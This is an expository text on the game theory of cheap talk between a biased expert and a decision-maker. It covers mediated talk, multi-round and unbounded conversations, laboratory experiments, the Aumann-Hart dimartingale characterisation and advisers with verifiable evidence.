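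At a bias of 3/10, the lower bound on the loss is 0.07, and the mediator reaches it. At a bias of 1/10, the bound is 0.03. The noisy channel and the two-round conversation both reach it, even though their intervals are quite different, because both lead to the action 0.1 when the sender is at 0. If the receiver were bound by the mediator's decision, the loss could fall further, to 0.054 at a bias of 3/10, but the receiver would often have to take actions it knew were too high.

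The formula also shows that a mediator is useless when the bias exceeds 1/2. Truth-telling requires that the average action never falls as the state rises. Since the action averages 1/2 over all states, its average in state 0 is at most 1/2. The sender in that state wants b, so the sender's loss there is at least (b − 1/2)². Putting this into the formula gives R of at least 1/12, which is the loss under babbling. Goltsman and colleagues prove the stronger result that, at such biases, even a decision-maker whose choices are binding should ignore the sender and always choose 1/2.

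### When the parties can do without a mediator

When the bias b is below 1/2, a conversation with a fixed number of rounds can match the best mediator if and only if b is at most 1/8. For b up to 1/8, the proof follows from the formula. The lowest interval in the two-round equilibrium has length 2b, so a sender at 0 gets the action b for certain.

For larger biases, Goltsman and colleagues argue by contradiction, supposing that some finite conversation reaches the bound. A sender of type 0 must then get the action b whatever the outcome of the lotteries. If one type likes some other gamble at least as much as getting b for certain, every higher type strictly prefers the gamble. The types who always get b therefore form an interval that starts at 0.

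Higher types can sometimes get b as well with a mediator, but not in a conversation, because both parties hear everything. Suppose some higher types shared the action b with the low types after one outcome of a lottery and separated from them after the other. The low types would have to get b after both outcomes. But b would then have to equal both the average of the low types alone and the average of a group that includes higher types, and these averages differ. So in a conversation only the lowest interval gets b, and that interval runs from 0 to 2b because b must be its midpoint.

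A sender whose state is just below 2b gets the action b, but it could imitate higher types instead. The receiver would then be sure that the state is above 2b and choose an action of at least 2b. The sender can also keep the action at or below 1/2 + b, the average of all states above 2b, by always picking the message that suggests the lowest states. If b is greater than 1/8, the sender prefers every action in that range to b, for the same reason that limits the monotonic two-round equilibrium, so it gains by exaggerating however the later rounds are structured.

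At a bias of 3/10, for example, a sender who observes a value just below 0.6 would want an action of almost 0.9 but get 0.3. By exaggerating, the sender would get an action between 0.6 and 0.8. The proof does not cover conversations without a fixed end.

The table gives the receiver's loss at four biases.

| Bias | Best single report | Two rounds | Best mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
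| 1/10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0300 |
| 3/10 | 0.0833 | 0.0793 | 0.0700 |
| 2/5 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 |

When the bias is small, a mediator cannot improve on two rounds of talk. At a bias of 3/10, a mediator yields more than three times the gain from two rounds. At 2/5, where Krishna and Morgan's two-round designs no longer work, a mediator still reduces the loss by 4 percent.

### Private signals in place of a mediator

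Blume and colleagues describe an early example, published by the game theorist Françoise Forges in 1985, of a game in which direct talk achieves nothing but mediated talk helps both sides. A mediator has to hear the sender's report, however, and the sender may not want to confide in anyone. Forges also explains how to get a mediator's effect without anyone hearing the report. If the parties privately observe related random signals before they talk, a single message can do whatever a mediator or a long conversation could. *A class of strategy-correlated equilibria in sender–receiver games* (Blume, 2012) also deals with correlated play of this kind.

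Forges's general results are for games with finitely many types and actions, but at a bias of 3/10 such a scheme is easy to build directly with three words, "red", "green" and "blue". Before the sender learns the state, a machine picks one word at random and privately tells the receiver that this word means "above 2/15" and that the other two mean "below". The machine then privately gives the sender two different words, one for low states and one for high states. The word for low states is always one that the receiver will read as "below". The word for high states is the receiver's "above" word with probability 45/52 and the other "below" word with probability 7/52.

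Suppose the receiver's word for "above" is "red". If the receiver hears "red", it knows the state is above 2/15 and chooses 17/30. If it hears "green", this may be the sender's word for low states or a failed attempt to report a high one. The odds are the same as when the mediator recommends 0.3, so 0.3 is again the best action.

The sender knows that its word for low states will lead to 0.3, and that its word for high states will lead to 17/30 with probability 45/52. The third word would lead to 17/30 with probability only 7/52, so it is never worth using. No mediator is needed, because the sender does not know whether its word for high states will lead to 17/30, and the receiver does not know which word the sender would have used in another state.

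A public lottery could not produce it, since both parties see the result. Someone still has to hand out the signals and keep them secret, but can do so before there is anything to report.

### Mediated talk in the laboratory

These schemes require people to trust a garbled message to the right degree. In *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) tested whether people do this, using a game with two equally likely states, s and t, and three actions for the receiver. The table gives each party's payoff from each action.

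| Receiver's action | Sender's payoff in s | Receiver's payoff in s | Sender's payoff in t | Receiver's payoff in t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 110 | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 120 |
| R | 60 | 100 | 130 | 90 |

With no information, the receiver's best action is R. Both parties would gain if a sender in state s could reveal the state and have the receiver choose L. But if the receiver believed a claim of s, it would answer any other message with C. That is terrible for a sender in state t, who would therefore claim s as well. With direct talk, the only equilibrium outcome is that the receiver always chooses R, and each party expects 95 points.

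In the mediated version, a computer passes on a report of t unchanged but turns a report of s into t half the time. A receiver who hears t now does best by choosing R, because the state may well be s. A sender in state t can therefore safely report it. In the informative equilibrium, the sender expects 107.5 points and the receiver 100.

In the experiment, 456 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology played 60 rounds in fixed roles with changing partners. In the last ten rounds of direct talk, senders in state t reported it 12 percent of the time, down from 39 percent in the first ten. With the mediator, they reported it 75 percent of the time. Receivers who heard s chose L in 68 percent of cases with the mediator and 13 percent without.

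Payoffs rose by much less than they could have. In the last ten rounds, senders averaged 85.8 points with the mediator and 80.9 without, while receivers averaged 90.4 with and 85.6 without. Even with the mediator, receivers earned less than the 95 they could have expected by ignoring every message and choosing R. One cause was that they chose C in 23 percent of cases after hearing t through the mediator, which is a mistake whatever they believe about the sender. Choosing C would make sense if the message had come directly, so Blume and colleagues suggest that about a fifth of the participants treated mediated talk as if there were no mediator.

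The wording of messages can matter too. In *Mediated talk*, the published version of the study, Blume, Lai and Lim (2023) report that mediation improved communication with several languages that fitted the mediator's rule, but failed with one that did not.

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, found that mediation made players more honest but did not improve outcomes. Their game models a dispute between two sides with private information rather than an expert advising a decision-maker. Two players divide 100 points, and each knows only whether it is itself strong or weak. If they fail to agree, the total shrinks to 70. A strong player takes all of it from a weak one, while equals share it. The players either send each other messages about their strength or report it confidentially to a computer. The computer then proposes a division or refuses to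 mediate, following the rule that is best for peace in theory.

The experiment had 12 sessions with 12 participants each. When half of the players were strong, weak players admitted their weakness in 31 percent of direct messages and in 57 percent of reports to the computer. When a third were strong, the figures were 30 and 64 percent. But agreement was no more frequent with the computer than with direct messages. If all players had been honest and obeyed the computer, agreement would have reached 87.5 percent when half were strong and 78 percent when a third were.

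Even small errors can undermine the mediation rule. When half of the players are strong, the computer sometimes proposes an equal split without revealing the opponent's strength. If everybody is honest, a strong player who gets this proposal faces a strong opponent with probability 4/7 and a weak one with probability 3/7. Fighting then yields 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50 points on average, the same as accepting. If even a few weak players pretend to be strong, fighting becomes the better choice. Honest strong players rejected more than a third of these proposals. Such errors lost the individual player few points, which may be why they persisted, but they caused many conflicts.

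Blume, Lai and Lim deliberately avoided this kind of indifference. In their game, turning 30 percent of the s reports into t would have been enough, but a receiver who heard t would then have been indifferent between C and R, so they chose 50 percent.

The uniform-quadratic model has no such edge, because the receiver can adjust its action by any amount. Suppose that at a bias of 3/10, a tenth of the senders below 2/15, chosen at random, wrongly told the mediator they were above it. The receiver's best response to a recommendation of 0.3 would rise only to about 0.31, and its best response to a recommendation of 0.567 would fall to about 0.559.

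## Conversations of three rounds and more in the same model

For biases between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed number of rounds can match the best mediator, but three or more rounds might still come closer than two. Goltsman and colleagues could not determine the best conversation in this range. In *Straight Talk*, Chen and colleagues answer the question for one class of conversations. Between 1/8 and 1/√8 (about 0.354), adding a round always helps within that class, but the gain is tiny.

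### What makes talk straight

In straight talk, the sender chooses between two messages in each round, and one of them ends the conversation. After the other message, the parties hold a jointly controlled lottery with two outcomes, one of which also ends the conversation. Only one sequence of messages and lottery outcomes therefore leads to any given round, the one in which each of them let the conversation continue.

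This class includes every conversation described so far in which the two parties talk directly and the equilibrium is the best of its kind. It even includes a single report that names one of several intervals, because that report can be treated as a conversation in which each interval has its own round, the types in that interval speak up in that round, and the lottery never ends the talk.

When the bias b is above 1/4, the first types to end the conversation must come from a middle interval. If all states below some cutoff ended it first, a sender at the cutoff would get an action far below its ideal and could do better by claiming a higher state, even if the receiver learned nothing more. If all states above a cutoff ended it first, senders just below the cutoff would join them, because the best action they could get by staying silent would be too low by about b. In both cases, honesty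 requires the same condition as a single report with two intervals, which is that b is below 1/4.

Once the middle types have left the conversation, two groups of types remain, one at the bottom of the scale and one at the top. In each later round, the lowest remaining types in one of these groups end the conversation.

### A third round at a bias of 1/4

At a bias of 1/4, a single report conveys nothing. Chen and colleagues give an example with three rounds, with cutoffs at about 0.078, 0.97 and 0.99:

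1. A sender between 0.078 and 0.97 says "middle". The talk ends and the receiver chooses 0.524.
2. Otherwise, a lottery stops the talk with probability 0.54, and the receiver chooses about 0.30, the average of the two end pieces.
3. If the talk goes on, a sender between 0.97 and 0.99 says "fairly high". The talk ends and the receiver chooses 0.98.
4. Otherwise, a second lottery stops the talk with probability 0.006, and the receiver chooses about 0.15.
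5. If the talk still goes on, the sender says whether the state is below 0.078 or above 0.99, and the receiver chooses 0.039 or 0.995.

Without steps 3 and 4, this would be the non-monotonic two-round design. The new element is the cut at 0.99.

A sender at 0.99 wants an action of 1.24, so it prefers 0.995 to 0.98. If the talk were certain to go on, it would wait rather than say "fairly high". But if it waits and the lottery stops the talk, the receiver will choose 0.15, and the sender's loss will be about 1.19 instead of the 0.068 it would lose at 0.98. A chance of stopping of less than 1 percent is therefore enough to cancel the small advantage of waiting.

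The lower types in the top piece speak first, for the same reason that low types avoided the gamble in the two-round conversation. Waiting gives a slightly higher average action but more variance, so only senders above 0.99 choose to wait.

Splitting the top piece does little for the receiver directly, because the piece is only 0.03 long. The benefit comes through the sender at 0, whose loss determines the receiver's loss at any given bias. That sender wants 0.25, and it does quite well if the first lottery stops the talk but badly if it has to identify itself and gets 0.039.

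Chen and colleagues explain how the extra cut helps this sender:

- Without the cut, a sender at 0.97 who got the chance to identify itself would receive 0.985. With the cut it receives 0.98, so saying "middle" becomes relatively more attractive.
- The upper end of the middle interval therefore moves up, which raises the action after "middle".
- That action was already too high for low types, so more of them now avoid "middle", and the bottom piece grows.
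- The action for the bottom piece, which is its midpoint, rises toward what a sender at 0 wants.

They caution that this account is incomplete, because the stopping probabilities have to change too.

### The size of the gain

For every bias between 1/8 and 1/√8, allowing one more round always makes the best straight talk better. To prove this, Chen and colleagues take an equilibrium of a given length and replace its last cutoff with two, keeping the others. They then show that suitable lotteries make every type honest again and that the lowest type's loss has fallen.

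The same step works in the running example with a bias of 3/10. With a lower cutoff of 0.035, the two-round design has an upper cutoff of about 0.978 and a loss of 0.07926. Adding a cut at 0.989 lowers the loss to 0.07924. The added cut hardly moves the other upper cutoff, and it requires a second lottery that stops the talk about 7 times in 1,000.

Further rounds add even less. In Chen and colleagues' plot, the total gain from allowing unlimited rounds instead of two is never more than about 0.00003. At a bias of 3/10, the first two rounds reduce the loss by about 0.004, and a mediator would reduce it by a further 0.009. All the later rounds together therefore achieve at most about 0.3 percent of that further reduction.

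The result is mainly of theoretical interest. With one report, closer interests allow more intervals. With more rounds, closer interests still lower the loss, but they do not necessarily lead to a more complicated conversation. For biases up to 1/8, two rounds do as well as any conversation can. Just above 1/8, where interests are further apart, no finite number of rounds achieves everything that straight talk can.

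### Why straight talk fails above 1/√8

The two-round design shows where the limit comes from. As the bias approaches the limit, the cutoffs approach 0 and 1, so the middle interval covers almost every state. The action after "middle" approaches 1/2. A sender who says "extreme" and gets to identify itself receives an action close to 0 or 1.

Let λ be the probability that the lottery stops the talk after "extreme", and let α be the action the receiver then chooses. Since α depends on the relative lengths of the two tiny end pieces, it can be any number between 0 and 1. The sender at 0 wants b and the sender at 1 wants 1 + b. Both must be indifferent between "middle" and "extreme":

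- sender at 0: (1/2 − b)² = λ(α − b)² + (1 − λ)b²
- sender at 1: (1/2 + b)² = λ(1 + b − α)² + (1 − λ)b²

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2b = λ(1 + 2b − 2α), and so α = 1/2 + b − b/λ. Putting this into the first equation and simplifying gives

(1 − 4b²)λ² − λ + 4b² = 0.

One solution is λ = 1. The talk then always stops and α is 1/2, so this is just babbling. The other is

λ = 4b²/(1 − 4b²).

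This is below 1 only if 8b² is below 1, so b must be below 1/√8. At a bias of 3/10, λ is about 0.56 and α is about 0.27. As b rises to the limit, λ rises to 1 and α to 1/2, and at that point "extreme" leads to the same action as "middle".

Adding more rounds does not raise this limit. Chen and colleagues prove that no straight talk that ends in finite time is informative when the bias is above 1/√8. Low types will avoid "middle" only if their chance of being identified later is small enough, and high types will avoid it only if theirs is large enough. Above the limit, no probability satisfies both conditions.

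Changing the receiver's response to a stop does not remove the conflict. For example, suppose the bias is 2/5, the end pieces have almost no length, and the receiver responds to a stop with 0.4, exactly what the sender at 0 wants. That sender will still accept at most a 6 percent chance of having to identify itself, because "middle" gives it 0.5, which is nearly as good. The sender at 1 needs at least a 23 percent chance.

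### Talk as a clock

Chen and colleagues replace the rounds with a clock to describe what happens as the number of rounds grows. The sender decides when, if ever, to say "stop". An alarm, whose timing does not depend on the state, may ring first. The receiver acts as soon as the sender speaks or the alarm rings. If the sender speaks, the receiver learns that the sender is one of the types that speak at that moment. If the alarm rings first, the receiver learns only that the sender has not spoken yet.

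In the equilibria studied, all the middle types say "stop" at the start. The alarm then rings immediately with substantial probability. If it does not ring, the clock sweeps through the top piece from its lower end, and each type there speaks at its own moment, which reveals the state exactly. The bottom types never speak, so if the clock runs out, the receiver knows that the state is in the bottom piece and chooses its midpoint.

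The risk of an alarm during the sweep has to keep each top type from waiting. A sender at state z who speaks on time gets the action z, which is b too low for it. Waiting until the turn of a type slightly higher, by a distance ε, would raise the action by ε and lower the sender's loss by about 2bε. But the alarm might ring in the meantime and lead to a much lower action y. If it rings at a rate m per unit of state, the expected cost of waiting is mε[(z + b − y)² − b²]. The two balance when

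m = 2b / [(z + b − y)² − b²].

With a bias of 1/4, a lower cutoff of 0.078 and a top piece that starts at 0.97, this rate falls from about 0.64 at the start of the sweep to 0.36 at the end. The alarm therefore rings during the sweep only about 1.5 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent at the start.

Such equilibria exist for biases from 1/8 up to 1/√8, but not above. The same equations describe a patient sender who advises a short-sighted receiver who acts at every instant. In this version, the chance that the alarm rings at a given moment becomes that moment's weight in the sender's payoff.

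### What the draft proves

*Straight Talk* is a draft dated November 2017 that does not seem to have appeared in a journal. Pavlov (2023), one of its authors, lists it as a working paper in *Curriculum Vitae*, and EconPapers' *Details about Gregory Pavlov*, updated in February 2026, shows no published version.

The draft proves that informative straight talk of every length from two rounds up exists between 1/8 and 1/√8, and that none of finite length exists above 1/√8. The proof of the theorem that another round always helps covers only equilibria whose later cuts all fall in the top piece. Equilibria with cuts in the bottom piece also exist, and Chen and colleagues conjecture that these are worse. Forges therefore reports the theorem as holding "within a particular class".

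Another conjecture is that, as the number of rounds grows, the best straight talk approaches the best equilibrium of the clock game. The draft states as a theorem that every clock equilibrium of this kind is the limit of some sequence of ordinary conversations, but the appendices contain no proof.

The other conjecture is that between 1/8 and 1/√8, no two-round conversation of any design beats the non-monotonic one of Krishna and Morgan. Chen and colleagues write in the introduction that they show this, but in the body they call it a conjecture. If it is false, the need for a third round might be a result of the restriction to straight talk.

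Besides the conversation with alternating intervals at a bias of 1/5, Chen and colleagues describe a nested one at a bias of 0.26. The sender has three possible first messages. One covers the states from 0.13 to 0.90 and ends the talk. Another covers the two strips just outside that interval, from 0.069 to 0.13 and from 0.90 to 0.97, and the third covers the two ends of the scale. After either of the last two messages, a lottery may end the talk, with probability 0.99 after the message for the strips and 0.59 after the one for the ends. If the talk continues, the sender says which of the two strips or ends contains the state. This is not straight talk, because two different first messages can lead to more conversation.

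The receiver's loss in this example is about 0.072, almost the same as in the best version of Krishna and Morgan's design at that bias. Chen and colleagues state that if one first message groups the two ends of the scale, it is best for everyone else to send a single message that ends the talk. That would rule out an advantage for nested designs, but not for every two-round design or for longer conversations.

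Even less is known about biases between 1/√8 and 1/2. A mediator can still help there, and direct conversation might also improve on babbling, though by less. The theorem about 1/√8 rules out such an improvement only for straight talk. Aumann and Hart's general characterisation of long conversations does not settle the question, because it applies to games with finitely many states and actions. Chen and colleagues add that using it here looks as hard as finding every equilibrium directly.

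## Conversations with no fixed last round

In the uniform-quadratic model, rounds after the second add almost nothing. But in some games with finitely many states and actions, every type of sender gains a great deal if the parties can talk for as long as they like, and no fixed number of rounds does as well. The general theory of long conversations also comes from work on finite games.

### From arms control to advice

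The theory began with games that contain no talk. Between 1966 and 1968, Aumann and Maschler, partly with Stearns, wrote a series of reports for the US Disarmament Agency. As Forges recounts, a main concern was that US forces would reveal their information by acting on it. The reports model two sides that play the same game repeatedly, when only one of them knows the payoffs. Only the long-run average payoff counts, so the informed side can use its early moves as messages without affecting its payoff from the game.

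In the simplest use of such messages, which Aumann, Maschler and Stearns called a joint plan, the informed side sends one signal and both sides then play in a way that reveals nothing more. This corresponds to a single report. In 1968 they found equilibria that no joint plan could produce, even with a lottery to choose among several plans. These equilibria required the informed side to disclose its information in two stages, with a jointly controlled lottery between them.

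In those games, the informed side's moves also affected the payoffs directly. Forges showed in 1984 that a second stage can benefit even an adviser who can only talk. In one of her examples, every type of sender gets a higher payoff from two reports with a lottery in between than from any single report.

### A two-stage example

The example below has the same property. It adapts one from *Long Persuasion Games* (Forges and Koessler, 2006), changing two of the sender's payoffs. The state is equally likely to be A or B, and the receiver has five actions.

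| Receiver's action | Sender's payoff in A | Receiver's payoff in A | Sender's payoff in B | Receiver's payoff in B | Best for the receiver if the chance of A is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | below 1/5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 1/5 to 2/5 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 2/5 to 3/5 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3/5 to 4/5 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | above 4/5 |

Without talk, the receiver chooses 3 and the sender gets nothing. An honest report is an equilibrium, because the sender would get 0 if the receiver believed a lie. It leads to action 5 or 1, so the sender gets 2 in state A and 1 in state B. Both types would rather keep the receiver in some doubt, since they do better with actions 2 and 4. A conversation can produce the right amount of doubt:

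1. The sender says "probably A" or "probably B". It chooses at random, so that the hint is right three times out of four.
2. After "probably B", the chance of A is 1/4. The talk ends and the receiver chooses 2, which gives the sender 3 in either state.
3. After "probably A", the chance of A is 3/4, and a fair lottery decides what happens next. If the talk stops, the receiver chooses 4, which gives the sender 4 in A and 5 in B.
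4. If the talk goes on, the sender names the state and the receiver chooses 5 or 1. The sender gets 2 in A and 1 in B.

After "probably A", the sender therefore expects (4 + 2)/2 = 3 in state A and (5 + 1)/2 = 3 in state B. "Probably B" also gives it 3, so it is willing to choose between the hints at random. Without the lottery it would not be willing to randomize, because it would always say "probably A" if that hint always led to action 4, and never say it if it always led to full disclosure.

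No single report gives the sender a payoff of 3 in either state. A sender that might send either of two messages in the same state must expect the same payoff from both, and only a few combinations of beliefs and responses meet this condition. Among these, the sender's highest payoff is 2.4 in state A and 7/3 in state B. A lottery before the report would only average such outcomes.

The receiver has less reason to welcome the conversation. Its expected payoff is about 8.3, compared with 7 from babbling and 10 from a single honest report. Unlike in the uniform-quadratic model, the sender and receiver rank the equilibria differently. Compared with the most informative single report, the longer exchange conveys less information and benefits only the sender.

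Another difference here is that neither type of sender is tempted to resume talking after a stop, because both prefer the action that follows a stop to being identified. For the same reason, both would rather stay silent when the lottery tells them to go on. The receiver can prevent this by treating silence as the answer "A". A sender in state A then gains nothing by staying silent, and a sender in state B gets 0 instead of 1.

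### Disclosure steps and lottery steps

For each step, the table gives the chance the receiver assigns to A and what each party expects from the rest of the conversation.

| Point in the conversation | Chance of A | Sender's expected payoff in A | Sender's expected payoff in B | Receiver's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 3 | 3 | 8.31 |
| After "probably B" | 1/4 | 3 | 3 | 7.75 |
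| After "probably A" | 3/4 | 3 | 3 | 8.88 |
| After "probably A" and a stop | 3/4 | 4 | 5 | 7.75 |
| After "probably A" and no stop | 3/4 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| After the sender then names A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| After the sender then names B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

When the sender discloses something, the receiver's belief changes but the expected payoffs of both sender types stay the same, because a type would never send a message that gave it a lower expected payoff than another message. When the parties hold a lottery, the sender types' expected payoffs change while the receiver's belief stays the same.

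After the sender names A, the table lists a payoff of 1 in state B, although action 5 would give a sender in state B nothing. This payoff is fictitious, because a sender in state B never names A at this point. Such entries are allowed as long as they are at least as high as what the type that never sends the message would get by sending it.

A random process is a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. Every column of the table has this property. For beliefs, the possibility of evidence that raises the chance of A must be balanced by the possibility of evidence that lowers it. Expected payoffs are martingales because they already take every continuation into account. Let p be the receiver's belief, x the list of expected payoffs for the sender's types, and β the receiver's expected payoff. These three form a dimartingale if they are a martingale and, at each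 step, either p or x stays the same. Aumann and Hart (1986), in *Bi-Convexity and Bi-Martingales*, studied the mathematics of these processes under the earlier name bi-martingales.

Hart used them in 1985 to describe every equilibrium payoff of the repeated games from the 1968 report. In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart did the same for conversations. Their theorem covers two-person games with finitely many states and actions in which one side is better informed, including games in which the sender also acts after the talk. It can be stated as follows:

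A pair (x, β) is an equilibrium payoff of a long conversation starting from belief p if and only if some dimartingale starts at (p, x, β) and ends at, or converges to, points that are equilibria without further talk.

Recording p, x and β after every message, as in the table, turns a conversation into a dimartingale. The parties can also turn a dimartingale into a conversation by following it as a script. They carry out each lottery step through a jointly controlled lottery with the right odds. For a disclosure step that should move the chance of A from p to q with probability π, the sender sends the corresponding message with probability πq/p in state A and π(1 − q)/(1 − p) in state B. For the hint "probably A", p is 1/2, q is 3/4 and π is 1/2, so these probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, as in the example.

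In a real conversation, both parties may speak at once, and a single round may mix disclosure with chance. Wolitzky notes that a model can separate the two without loss of generality, with the sender speaking in odd rounds and a lottery held in even ones. According to Amitai (1996), in *Cheap-Talk with Incomplete Information on Both Sides*, two different messages are enough to produce every equilibrium payoff when only one side has private information. But when both sides have private information, Amitai shows that for every number n, some game has equilibrium payoffs that the players can reach only with at least n possible messages.

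### The four frogs

The theorem does not limit the number of steps. Aumann and Hart used a geometric example known as the "four frogs" to see whether a limit would matter. A simple numerical version plots the chance of A against a single payoff for the sender, although a real sender has a payoff for each type, and all of these payoffs must stay the same in a disclosure step.

Suppose the talk can end at only four points:

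- chance 1/3, payoff 0
- chance 0, payoff 2
- chance 2/3, payoff 3
- chance 1, payoff 1

The conversation starts at a chance of 1/3 and a payoff of 1. Each step has two equally likely results, one of which ends the conversation.

| Current chance and payoff | Kind of step | Result that ends the talk | Result that continues it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 and 1 | lottery | 1/3 and 0 | 1/3 and 2 |
| 1/3 and 2 | disclosure | 0 and 2 | 2/3 and 2 |
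| 2/3 and 2 | lottery | 2/3 and 3 | 2/3 and 1 |
| 2/3 and 1 | disclosure | 1 and 1 | 1/3 and 1 |

Each point is the average of its two results, and each step changes only the belief or only the payoff. The last row leads back to the start, so the conversation can repeat the cycle any number of times and has no maximum length. It lasts two steps on average, and fewer than one in 1,000 conversations goes beyond ten steps.

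Now suppose the parties set a deadline. To change anything, the last step before it would have to lead to two end points that share either a belief or a payoff, and no two of the four do. The last step therefore changes nothing, and the same argument then rules out the step before it, and so on back to the first. With any deadline, however distant, the only possible starting points are the four end points themselves.

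Aumann and Hart describe this using bi-convex sets. A set is bi-convex if, whenever two of its points share a belief or a payoff, it contains every point on the line between them. To find what conversations with a deadline can achieve, one starts from the equilibria without talk and keeps adding such lines until the set is bi-convex. The four end points are already a bi-convex set, because no two of them share a belief or a payoff. The procedure therefore does not reach the starting point, although a conversation without a deadline connects it to the four end points.

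This argument depends on exact incentives. Suppose the parties follow the circle but must stop after 20 steps. Ten of those steps are lotteries that each end the talk half the time. Even a sender that always chose the message that prolongs the talk would reach the deadline less than once in 1,000 attempts, so it could gain very little by departing from the plan. The deadline still destroys the equilibrium, because equilibrium rules out even a small gain from departing.

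### A job interview without a time limit

A game has many more points at which the talk could end than the four in the diagram, because the receiver has a best response to every belief. Any of these extra points might allow a shortcut. In 1984, Forges found payoffs that reproduce the four frogs in a game where the sender only talks.

At Aumann's suggestion, Forges later gave the example a concrete meaning. In her *Equilibria with Communication in a Job Market Example* (1990), an employer decides whether to hire an applicant and for which position. The applicant's private information is how much they like varied tasks, not how able they are. Some equilibrium payoffs require two rounds of disclosure, and others require an interview with no deadline. With no deadline, every type of applicant does far better than in any interview of limited length.

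The applicant's gain does not show that the employer gains too. *Separation of joint plan equilibrium payoffs from the min-max functions* (Simon, 2002) gives a variant in which both gain. Before the state is known, each expects a higher payoff from one conversation without a deadline than from any equilibrium with a limited number of rounds.

Chen and colleagues expect no such jump for straight talk in the uniform-quadratic model. They also note that Forges's interview is not straight talk, because after some of its lotteries the parties keep talking whatever the outcome.

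Even a conversation without a deadline cannot always replace a mediator. In the job-market game, a mediator or correlated signals that the parties receive beforehand can support outcomes that no direct conversation can. This limitation applies to talk between two people, but Forges proved that with four or more participants, direct talk can achieve everything a mediator can.

### Unbounded talk and endless talk

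A conversation is unbounded if it always ends but no fixed number of rounds is certain to be enough. The four frogs example is unbounded, except for an infinite run of coin tosses, which has zero probability. A conversation is endless if it may really go on forever, with the receiver acting only after infinitely many messages. No receiver can wait that long, so a theorem that needed endless talk would be hard to apply to real advice.

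The Aumann-Hart theorem allows both conversations that end and conversations that never do. Its dimartingale only has to converge, and a process can converge without ever reaching its limit, for example by taking smaller and smaller steps. Forges observes that the theorem does not rule out games that need endless talk, but that no such game is known. The conversations in her own examples all end in finite time. It is therefore reasonable to conjecture that in finite games, talk that ends can achieve every equilibrium payoff of long cheap talk, but the question is open.

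### Why the theorem is hard to use

With two states, the process consists of four numbers, one for the belief, two for the sender's payoffs and one for the receiver's. With 100 states it consists of 200 numbers, 99 for the belief, 100 for the sender's payoffs and one for the receiver's. The geometric procedure's two lines, one for equal beliefs and one for equal payoffs, are then in a space that nobody can picture, and the procedure is also not sufficient for unbounded talk. Wolitzky therefore describes the characterisation as hard to apply outside simple examples.

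In the uniform-quadratic model, the sender's payoffs form a curve over an interval of states, and the belief is a distribution over that interval. The theorem deals only with finite lists of payoffs and probabilities, so it does not formally cover this model.

Replacing the interval with a grid of states does not avoid the problem, because a coarse grid changes what the sender can credibly reveal. Suppose the bias is 1/10 and the only possible states are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. A sender who sees 0.2 wants an action of 0.3. If the receiver believes every report, the closest actions the sender can get are 0.2 and 0.4, which are equally far from 0.3, so the sender has no reason to lie. Full revelation is therefore an equilibrium with a single report, whereas with a continuous state a single report can reveal at most whether the state is above 0.3. The grid must be much finer to resemble the original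 model, and that makes the number of dimensions large.

### When the sender can prove the facts

Some advisers can back their claims with evidence, as when a company shows its accounts or an applicant shows a diploma. Forges and Koessler (2008) extend the theory to advisers who can prove what they know but may withhold the proof. Their example shows that the timing of the proof can matter.

This game has the payoffs of the two-stage example, except that action 1 gives the sender 5 in state A and action 5 gives it 6 in state B. Each type of sender now wants the receiver to mistake it for the other. In state A, the sender gets 2 if the receiver knows the truth and 5 if the receiver is convinced that the state is B. Talk alone conveys nothing, however long it lasts, even with a mediator. The receiver always chooses action 3, and the sender gets 0.

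Now suppose the sender has a document that proves the state. If it can send only one message, then in its best equilibrium it shows the document a third of the time in state A and otherwise stays silent. In state B it always stays silent. After silence, the chance of A is 2/5, so the receiver is indifferent between actions 2 and 3. The receiver chooses action 2 with probability 2/3, which gives the sender an expected payoff of 2 in either state. A sender in state A would also get 2 by showing the document, so it is willing to randomize.

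With several rounds, the parties can instead use the earlier four-step conversation. The sender gives its unreliable hint, and after "probably A" the lottery determines whether the talk stops. If the talk continues, the sender shows the document instead of naming the state. If the sender refuses, the receiver chooses 3 and the sender gets 0. The sender again expects 3 in either state, which is more than it gets from any single message. The receiver expects about 8.3, which is more than the 7.5 it gets in the sender's favourite one-message equilibrium but less than the 10 it would get if the sender always showed the document at once.

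The sender has to show the document last. If the sender showed it at the start, the receiver would know the state and the lottery would have no effect. The document must still be available, because without it the receiver could not believe what the sender says if the outcome of the lottery is to continue.

Forges and Koessler again describe the possible equilibrium payoffs with dimartingales. Their main change to Aumann and Hart's theorem is to require that the sender expect, at every stage, at least as much as it can guarantee itself. Each stage needs a separate check because what the sender can guarantee may change during the conversation.

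In a revised version from November 2006, Forges and Koessler also require the receiver to respond sensibly to unexpected messages. The conversation with the late document passes this test. If the sender refuses to show the document, the receiver may conclude that both states are equally likely, and its best action is then 3. Babbling fails the test, although in ordinary cheap talk the receiver can always ignore the sender. A sender in state A could show its document, and a sensible receiver would then have to choose 5, which gives the sender 2 instead of 0.

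## One unknown fact, several decisions

In every conversation so far, the receiver acts once, after the talk has ended. But many advisers speak before each of several decisions that depend on the same fact. For example, an investment adviser who knows how good a fund is may recommend each month how much a client should put into it. *Dynamic strategic information transmission* (Golosov, Skreta and colleagues, 2014) shows that under certain conditions such a client can learn the exact state from a biased adviser after a finite number of decisions.

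The sender knows the state from the start, and the state never changes. In each period the sender sends a message and the receiver chooses an action. Each party adds up its losses over all periods, possibly giving later ones less weight. The receiver sees none of its losses until the end, because otherwise it could work out the state from the first loss.

### An early decision in place of a lottery

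The sender evaluates a series of actions as it would a lottery over them. If the actions are 0.3 and 0.7 in two successive periods, its total loss is exactly twice its expected loss from a fair coin toss between them. An early decision can therefore deter exaggeration in the same way as the risk that the conversation stops does in two-round talk.

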